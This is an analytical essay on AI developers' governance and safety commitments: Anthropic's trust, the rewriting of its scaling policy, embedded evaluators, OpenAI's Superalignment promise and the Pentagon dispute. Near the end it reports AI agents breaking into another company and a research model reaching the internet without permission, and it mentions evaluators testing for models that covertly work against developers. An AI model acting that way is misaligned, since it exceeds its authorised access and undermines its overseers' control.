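### Anthropic's trust

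Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside. TIME reports that Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter before he left. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, investors and customers kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

He had good reason to say so. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as a spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The directors it chooses must also weigh shareholders' interests alongside the company's public purpose, which OpenAI's directors did not have to do in 2023. These features reassured the customers, but they also make the trust a weaker check. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, still thought something like the OpenAI crisis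 could happen at Anthropic.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a special class of shares that would let the trust elect a gradually increasing number of Anthropic's directors. In late 2023 the trust had the right to elect one of five directors, and this was due to rise to three. Since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, it has had the right to elect four of seven, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic therefore kept its promise to hand over a majority of the board, even though new investors might have preferred that it didn't.

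Who the trust appoints matters at least as much as how many directors it appoints. It has chosen Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix and is now the lead independent director, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to Reuters. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because regulators won't let a drug company sell a product until trials show that it is safe. But none of the three is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Zvi describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Directors with these backgrounds might be excellent at spotting a badly run company and still accept the managers' word that a model is safe.

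Under the trust's original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The designers described this as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly. After the listing, if Zvi has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through special shares, which they get almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

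In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overrule the directors, whereas Anthropic's staff could overrule theirs by voting, if the founders agreed. This may be more orderly, and employees who have promised their shares to charity may care more than most about the mission. But the trust can resist Anthropic's management only when the staff and founders don't support that management.

The founders vote their 50.1% through a company in which each of the seven remaining founders has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amodei therefore can't control that block alone, unlike Musk at xAI or Zuckerberg at Meta. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, also has a vote, chairs the board and sits on the committee that handles nominations. Each founder is listed as holding more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders can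 therefore help to overrule the trustees while having a large financial stake in the company, which the trustees do not have.

No public record shows the trust, or the directors it elected, forcing Anthropic to give up money for safety. Amodei himself promised on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports, and he also announced the training delay. The trust may have pressed for caution in private, or it may have agreed with him. Outsiders can learn whether the trust makes a difference only if the founders want to go ahead and the directors it elected refuse. Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks that will happen long after the period in which the company expects AI to transform the world.

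### DeepMind asks for independence

Unlike Anthropic's founders, who wrote their governance rules while they still owned the company, DeepMind's founders had to ask a parent company for theirs. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, whose members Google never named publicly. They then spent years negotiating for more autonomy.

Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that a single corporation shouldn't control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended its talks with DeepMind, and Hassabis told staff so in April 2021. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

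The founders had little bargaining power. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The researchers could have resigned, but they would have needed another owner with enough computing power. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

Only Google could change the arrangement, and it refused. No decision by the promised ethics board against Google's commercial interest has become public. The founders' beliefs were sincere and well known, but they were almost no help in predicting this outcome. Hassabis nevertheless gained influence over Google's AI, so his views may still affect its safety decisions. But because the legal plan failed, a successor with different views would inherit his job without any of the limits he had once asked for.

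### Outsiders with an employee's access

The designs so far depend on directors knowing what is happening inside the company. Embedded evaluators are a more recent attempt to deal with that problem. They are outsiders who would have access like an employee's and would publish what they found. Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit them, and Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group and which it pays directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This was an odd choice. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job while also doing other significant business with the developer.

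In October Anthropic gave much fuller access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged employees to talk to them as colleagues. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

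OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four organisations are more restrictive:

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and the handling of risks | Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to freely and can remove confidential evidence from reports |
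| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first study covers that run only, and the scope of a second is undecided |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training; six weeks | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

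The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

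Some terms do protect the evaluators. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable, though it may do so for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees told Apollo, Apollo can tell readers so. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main purpose of such evaluators. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge.

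They are right that OpenAI fell short of its pledge. Its chief executive had promised an employee's access two months earlier, and most people wouldn't take that to mean a six-week project with a list of approved contacts. OpenAI still did more than any law required.

Anthropic came much closer to keeping its promise, at least with METR. On 5 November, two weeks before the listing, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report on the dangers of automating AI research. Few companies would choose to have outsiders publish on their risks in the month they sold shares. But Zvi thinks both companies have found the original idea harder to carry out than they expected, because even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets.

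The gap between the two companies fits the humanist account fairly well. Amodei had proposed the idea and argued for it at length, and Altman had adopted it within days. Anyone who inferred from this that Amodei cared more would have correctly predicted that Anthropic would give better access. But Anthropic also presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful developer, so it had more to gain from being generous, which would have led to the same prediction.

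Either company can let its agreements lapse without asking a trust, a foundation or an attorney general. The evaluators can't stop a release, but they can give directors a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had no such source in 2023. Almost two years after voting to dismiss Altman, Sutskever still didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its safety review.

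## Safety promises that were rewritten or dropped

A developer can also try to bind itself by announcing what it will do if its models become dangerous, without setting up a trust or a charity. Supporters of the emergent-institution account often cite such promises because developers dropped several of the best-known ones before they became hard to keep.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, were working on the idea that a company should name the safeguards it needs before its models gain a dangerous ability. Anthropic thanked them for their help in the first version of its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted Anthropic's models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, and placed its latest model, Claude 2,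 at ASL-2. A later model would count as ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would then need much stronger security for the model's weights, and could release the model only after experts had tried hard and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models improved faster than its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It also refused to use other companies' recklessness as an excuse, writing that a catastrophic risk from their models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government proposal, the company wrote that it was "unilaterally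 adopting" the policy and that the promise to pause was perhaps its most notable part.

Anthropic then revised the policy several times:

| Version | Main changes to what Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Still promises "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but may lower the safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
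| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | No longer aims to protect ASL-3 models from theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the general promise to pause |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Adds that Anthropic remains free to pause and "would strongly consider" it; guarantees full risk reports to fewer employees |

The 2024 exception substantially changed the original promise, but Anthropic put it in a footnote. GovAI explains that the exception let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

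Before version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic started with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For instance, protecting model weights against government hackers became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

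Anthropic still promises to delay a model when it is clearly ahead. But the promise covers only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams, and only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Since the leading American companies are often just a few months apart, Anthropic may never be in that position.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

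Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the officer responsible for the policy, gave his reasons in an interview for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic had hoped its promises would help bring about legislation or an international treaty, but this hadn't happened. He argued that if Anthropic stopped training while others continued, it would have no credibility when it talked about the risks. Kaplan also told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

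Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the original idea with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, led the rewriting but gave a different reason for it. He said the policy needed changing mostly because it was badly designed, and that the prospects for regulation had been poor for some time.

He thought some of its requirements were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the higher danger thresholds within two years. Meeting the security requirements in that time would have meant pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic adds that RAND, a research organisation, considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

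Karnofsky also thought the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have done the company enormous damage, so its staff were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think they had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself. His testimony is unusually good evidence for the emergent-institution account because he was an insider defending the company.

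Karnofsky doubted that anyone would have followed if Anthropic had paused. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. He expected a company that paused on such evidence to look alarmist and to spur on its rivals, who would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. He preferred ambitious goals that people could reach, and gave the example of a runner who does better chasing a personal record than a world record.

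Critics mostly accepted that rivals were a real problem but disputed the word "cannot". Transformer calls "will not" more accurate, because Anthropic could have paused and accepted the consequences. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted safety promises from any developer.

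GovAI disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. It had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and it pointed out that the exception made the promise conditional anyway. GovAI's reasoning is a good argument for honesty, and it also implies that a sceptic who read the footnote would have predicted Anthropic's behaviour better than someone who believed its employees.

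### Change of mind or rationalisation?

One way to judge the decision is by whether the reasons for it were new. Competition wasn't new, because Anthropic had considered careless rivals in 2023 and promised not to use them as an excuse. The slow progress of regulation wasn't new either, by Karnofsky's own account. But the inconclusive tests were new, and Anthropic could only have learned about that problem by running them. They are a good reason to change what triggers a pause, but a weaker reason to give up the general promise to pause.

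The timing of these changes looks suspicious. Less than two months before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests. About a week before activation, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

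An innocent explanation for this pattern is that people tend to discover a rule's flaws when they have to apply it. The written case also can't have been much of a burden, since Anthropic had already published a similar report on Opus 4.6 that the policy didn't require. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the larger change since February 2025, a year before it took effect.

Anthropic's valuation had also risen, from about $4 billion when it made the promise to $380 billion when it dropped it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. A week before the change, Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his household had a great deal to gain from the company's growth. None of this proves a motive, because almost anything Anthropic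 did in 2026 came after an enormous rise in its value.

Better evidence probably exists inside Anthropic. Drafts from early 2025 would show whether staff first complained about distorted tests or about falling behind. They might also show whether anyone seriously considered a smaller promise, such as a pause of up to three months, which would have answered many of the objections about feasibility while still requiring some sacrifice from the company. Outsiders could also watch how Anthropic responds if the leading rivals adopt strong safeguards. It has said it would then match them and delay its models until it could. If it found a new reason to continue instead, its earlier reasons would look like excuses.

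Karnofsky's reasons seem sincere, and some of them are good. For prediction, though, it matters more whether Anthropic would have kept the promise without him, and it probably wouldn't have. Anthropic added the 2024 exception before he joined full-time, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind made allowances for careless rivals in 2025. His influence is easier to see in what replaced the promise, since a different author might have removed the pause and added much less. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals on which it will publicly grade itself.

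### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find within four years ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI was buying chips quickly. If its total supply grew fivefold, the team's share would fall to 4%. But keeping the promise would have required the biggest sacrifice in the first year, when chips were very scarce.

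In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved their team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20%.

This is one of Ruthenis's own examples, but a defender of safety work inside developers disagrees with his reading. The defender argues that a purely self-interested company would have promised less, promised nothing or kept its word, because the bad publicity hurt OpenAI more than making the promise helped it. The defender instead attributes what happened to the upheaval on the board. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and then lost his own seat, so the team lost its most powerful supporter.

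This is plausible, but bad publicity doesn't show that the company wasn't pursuing power, because an organisation can harm itself while following its usual priorities. The managers who refused the requests needed chips that week, and nobody could have told them exactly how much breaking the promise would hurt the company a year later.

The dates of the refusals would help show whether the change of board explains them, but OpenAI hasn't published those records. If managers turned down most of the requests before November 2023, the change of board can't be the reason. The board explanation becomes much stronger if the team got what it needed until then. OpenAI dissolved another safety group, its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024, almost a year after the board crisis, which is slight evidence against attributing everything to that one dispute.

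Even if the board explanation is right, it only partly supports the humanist account. It would mean that people mattered, but also that the promise depended on one man's standing in the company. OpenAI had announced the promise publicly without giving anyone the power to enforce it.

### Allowing for careless rivals

The three companies with the oldest frameworks all made their promises depend on what others do:

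| Developer | First framework | How the developer later allowed for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024: may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025: may adopt its own safeguards only if others across the field adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

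OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than those of a careless rival. Google DeepMind used much looser wording, describing its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry a year before Anthropic did something similar.

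Each of these exceptions is reasonable on its own. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, holding back a similar one may protect nobody. But now, once one company relaxes its safeguards, the others can cite that as a reason to relax theirs.

In 2018, after employees protested about a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It deleted the list of banned uses in February 2025, on the day it published Google DeepMind's revised safety framework. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead AI development.

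Military revenue is a weak explanation for this. That July the Pentagon offered Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than 0.1% of Google's annual revenue. The US government's goodwill was probably worth more to Google. Rivals had also already become more open to military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic both made their models available to American defence agencies that November.

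Hassabis had spent years trying to keep DeepMind's technology under independent control, so a forecaster relying on his earlier views would have been wrong. He may have changed his mind because the world had become more dangerous, but leaders at several competing companies changed theirs in the same direction within about a year. Competitive pressure explains that pattern more easily.

### Why the frameworks look alike

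Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's, according to GovAI. Most share a basic design in which the company names dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, tests its models for them, and lists the safeguards it would need if a model had them. Imitation, government pressure and shared staff, the three processes that DiMaggio and Powell identified, could each have produced this similarity.

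Imitation best explains the first few months after Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, which they did three and eight months later, and GovAI says that many companies modelled theirs on it. The exception for when rivals are careless seems to have spread by imitation too. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024, and the other two followed within six months. But METR had suggested such an exception to all developers in 2023, so the companies may have been copying METR rather than each other.

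Shared staff and advisers could also explain why the earliest policies resembled each other. Christiano had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders. He advised Anthropic on its policy and became one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board. People who already agreed about the dangers would probably have written similar policies even if they had never read each other's. This explanation is much weaker for Amazon, Microsoft or Meta, which had fewer of these ties.

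Government pressure explains when those companies joined. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI each published a framework or a draft in the weeks before the Paris summit. No law then required them to. California, New York and the European Union later began to require published frameworks, and their legislators drew on what the companies had already written.

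A few people who knew each other devised the framework, companies copied it, governments asked for it by a deadline, and legislators finally made it compulsory. The humanist account explains the beginning of this history well but the end badly. Once the law requires a framework, a new chief executive can't easily abolish it, but she can still decide how strict it is, because none of these laws requires a developer to promise to pause.

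### Promises that developers kept

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards, as its policy required, although it hadn't shown that the model was dangerous. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe.

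The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. To make them work, Anthropic had to change its production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and get the companies that resell its models to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without the policy, because some employees would have made it a priority and others wouldn't. He is less sure that the result justified the effort.

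Anthropic says it managed this at "reasonable costs", so under the emergent-institution account it can be read as a promise the company could keep without much sacrifice. But Amodei describes a greater sacrifice in a reply to a critic, which Zvi reprints. He says that the filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their more permissive models. Anthropic has still kept the filters for more than a year. This is the best example in this record of a written promise changing what a developer did.

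The other promises that Anthropic kept were easier. In late 2025 it promised to report on the sabotage risk of each new model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published a report for the next such model in February 2026. By April, according to Anthropic, it had met two of the goals in its new Roadmap by launching some ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. But it dropped a promise to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance less than five months after making it. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic now guarantees access to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely.

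Almost nobody recorded a forecast beforehand, so the table below lists, for each promise, the account under which the actual outcome would have been most likely. Anthropic, which publishes more safety promises than most developers, made six of the nine, so the rows are far from independent.

| Promise | Cost when due | Outcome | Which account foresaw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Possibly years of training, and its place among the leaders | Anthropic dropped it in 2026, before any pause was due | Emergent-institution and competitive-pressure |
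| Anthropic, 2023: keep its finances ready for a pause | Slower growth and smaller computing contracts | Missing from version 3.0's governance commitments; Anthropic has since disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments | Emergent-institution and competitive-pressure |
| Anthropic, 2023: define the next level's tests before reaching the current one | Some research time | Anthropic dropped it in March 2025 | Emergent-institution, though the low cost makes this a poor fit |
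| Anthropic, 2023: stronger safeguards for ASL-3 models | Engineering work, blocked customers, some lost sales | Anthropic kept it in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard | Humanist; also emergent-institution if the cost counts as small |
| Anthropic, 2025: sabotage reports for more capable models | Staff time | Anthropic kept it in February 2026 | All three |
| Anthropic, February 2026: unredacted risk reports for all regular-clearance staff | A higher risk of leaks | Anthropic narrowed it in July 2026 | None clearly |
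| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of its computing power for Superalignment | Scarce chips that its products also needed | OpenAI never delivered it and dissolved the team in 2024 | Emergent-institution; humanist if the board crisis was the cause |
| OpenAI, 2023: safeguards that don't depend on rivals | None yet | OpenAI added an exception in April 2025 | Competitive-pressure |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Small contracts, but perhaps a lot of government goodwill | Google removed it in February 2025 | Competitive-pressure |

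## Safety choices that cost the developer something

If Ruthenis is right, AI developers will abandon any safety measure that seriously threatens their power. He also did something critics rarely do and recorded in advance how he expected a particular case to end. In early 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still arguing over the military's use of Claude, he wrote that he didn't expect Anthropic's refusal to last. He thought the dispute would most likely end in one of four ways:

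1. Anthropic would seem to win and keep the work, then give up its limits little by little under quiet pressure.
2. The government would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct companies to supply what national defence needs, and Anthropic would comply.
3. Anthropic would give in straight away.
4. Anthropic would hold out, and the government would destroy it.

He named two other outcomes that would noticeably improve his opinion of the company. Anthropic might keep both the work and its limits, with no erosion later. Or it might lose the work "at great cost" and still survive as a leading developer.

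### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

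In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. Days later he declared the company a supply-chain risk instead, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The label keeps defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and officials normally reserve it for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

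Hegseth made the decision formal on 3 March under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic challenged the decision under each law in a separate court, with opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, and had no real reason to think it would sabotage its own model. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The second designation was still in force.

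On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one. The first law concerns risks from an "adversary", but the second covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority could therefore uphold the designation because Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation, without finding that Anthropic meant harm. Claude had already declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

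Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock-market listing, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still a risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

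### Was it a great cost?

None of the four outcomes that Ruthenis expected has happened. Anthropic didn't give in, and the government neither compelled it nor destroyed it. Gradual erosion is unlikely for now, because there is little military work left. By June the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. The last outcome on his list, in which Anthropic loses the work and survives, is the closest match, but he specified that the loss must be great and didn't define "great".

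The contract was small, worth about 4% of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic earned in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in the contract's value about every 26 hours. The label probably did more damage, since it also affected what defence contractors could buy. Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but the company was suing the government when it made that estimate. If a large loss means more than 5% of a year's revenue, the threshold would be $1.75 billion, based on Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the year to September.

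The company's revenue grew so quickly that any losses are hard to see. Figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) and Zvi imply that it rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, just after the designation. A sceptic can fairly say that a company growing this fast hasn't suffered much.

But nobody knew in February that this would happen. Amodei says the company's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future". The refusal was a huge risk by Ruthenis's own forecast too, because one of the four outcomes he expected was that the government would destroy Anthropic for refusing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic was still warning investors in October that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however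 the lawsuits ended.

So the episode counts against Ruthenis's model, though only moderately. He said "most" of his probability was on the four outcomes. If he meant 80%, he left at most 20% for this one, and the episode would favor a model that gave it 50% over his by at least 2.5 to 1.

One of his readers suggested, more cynically, that Anthropic refused in order to protect its own future power, because giving in would teach officials that they could make a developer train its AI systems however they liked. That may have been part of the reason. But if Anthropic had given in, a supporter of the model could equally have said that it was protecting its power by keeping the government friendly, so the model can't predict whether the company will give in.

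OpenAI is a more useful comparison. It signed with the same customer in the same week that Anthropic refused, a difference that competitive pressure does not easily explain. Amodei's beliefs explain it easily, but so might the risk of losing staff if he gave way, since many had joined Anthropic because it seemed principled. The comparison would be weaker if OpenAI's agreement contained similar limits.

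Ruthenis was right that the Pentagon would find a more willing supplier, so the refusal may have changed who serves the military more than what the military can do. He may also be right that Anthropic's limits will erode, only later than he expected. Lin noted that officials had kept discussing the use of Mythos, one of Anthropic's newest models, for sensitive work. If Anthropic returns to military work, outsiders will need to know exactly what its limits were to tell whether they have weakened, and the two sides already disagree about what they were. Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic also forbids weapons development and battlefield management, which would make its restrictions much broader than the two uses it usually names.

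### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic probably gave up more sales by restricting Mythos than by refusing the Pentagon. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both those who defend computer systems and those who attack them. Anthropic at first offered it only to selected partners, so they could repair their systems while the company built stronger safeguards against misuse.

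Zvi quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei adds that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense. The four-month delay is well over the one-month threshold for a finished model, although ordinary testing would have taken up some of that time anyway.

Outsiders know little about how the company reached this decision. Amodei writes "we" throughout, so it isn't clear who argued for the restriction or whether anyone opposed it. He also wrote his account in October, while defending the company against a critic.

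A company with no special concern for safety might have limited access to Mythos in a similar way. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down hospitals in March, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and lost customers. Large models are also expensive to run, and a developer short of computing power might limit access for that reason alone. Publicity is another possible motive. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings this year have always come close to a product launch or a fundraising round. It also mentions that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

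Fear of lawsuits, which would have affected any chief executive, is a better explanation for the four months without general sales than publicity, which could explain the announcement but poorly explains the delay. Even so, Ruthenis expects safety policies to give way whenever they would hold up a very profitable release, and this release was delayed. He could reply that Anthropic lost only revenue. It could still use Mythos in its own research, so its progress towards more capable models may not have slowed.

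Amodei says the stronger safeguards were ready by June, when the restriction ended. If a rival was also about to release a comparable model, competition may have determined the date. Anthropic's internal records from that spring would show whether staff were tracking the safeguards or the rival more closely.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI gave up time as well as sales. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* gives OpenAI's account of the second pause.

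How much time OpenAI lost is hard to judge. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead, but OpenAI lost less than that if its researchers had other useful work to do. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Altman, the board's safety committee or research managers pressed for either pause.

Any competent company would probably have paused in September. A model had got onto the internet without permission, only months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and a second break-in could have been ruinous. Vaughan's version of the emergent-institution account is consistent with such pauses, since NASA also grounded the shuttle when a danger was obvious. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that anyone's convictions mattered. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't met its safety standards, is better evidence because no public disaster forced it.

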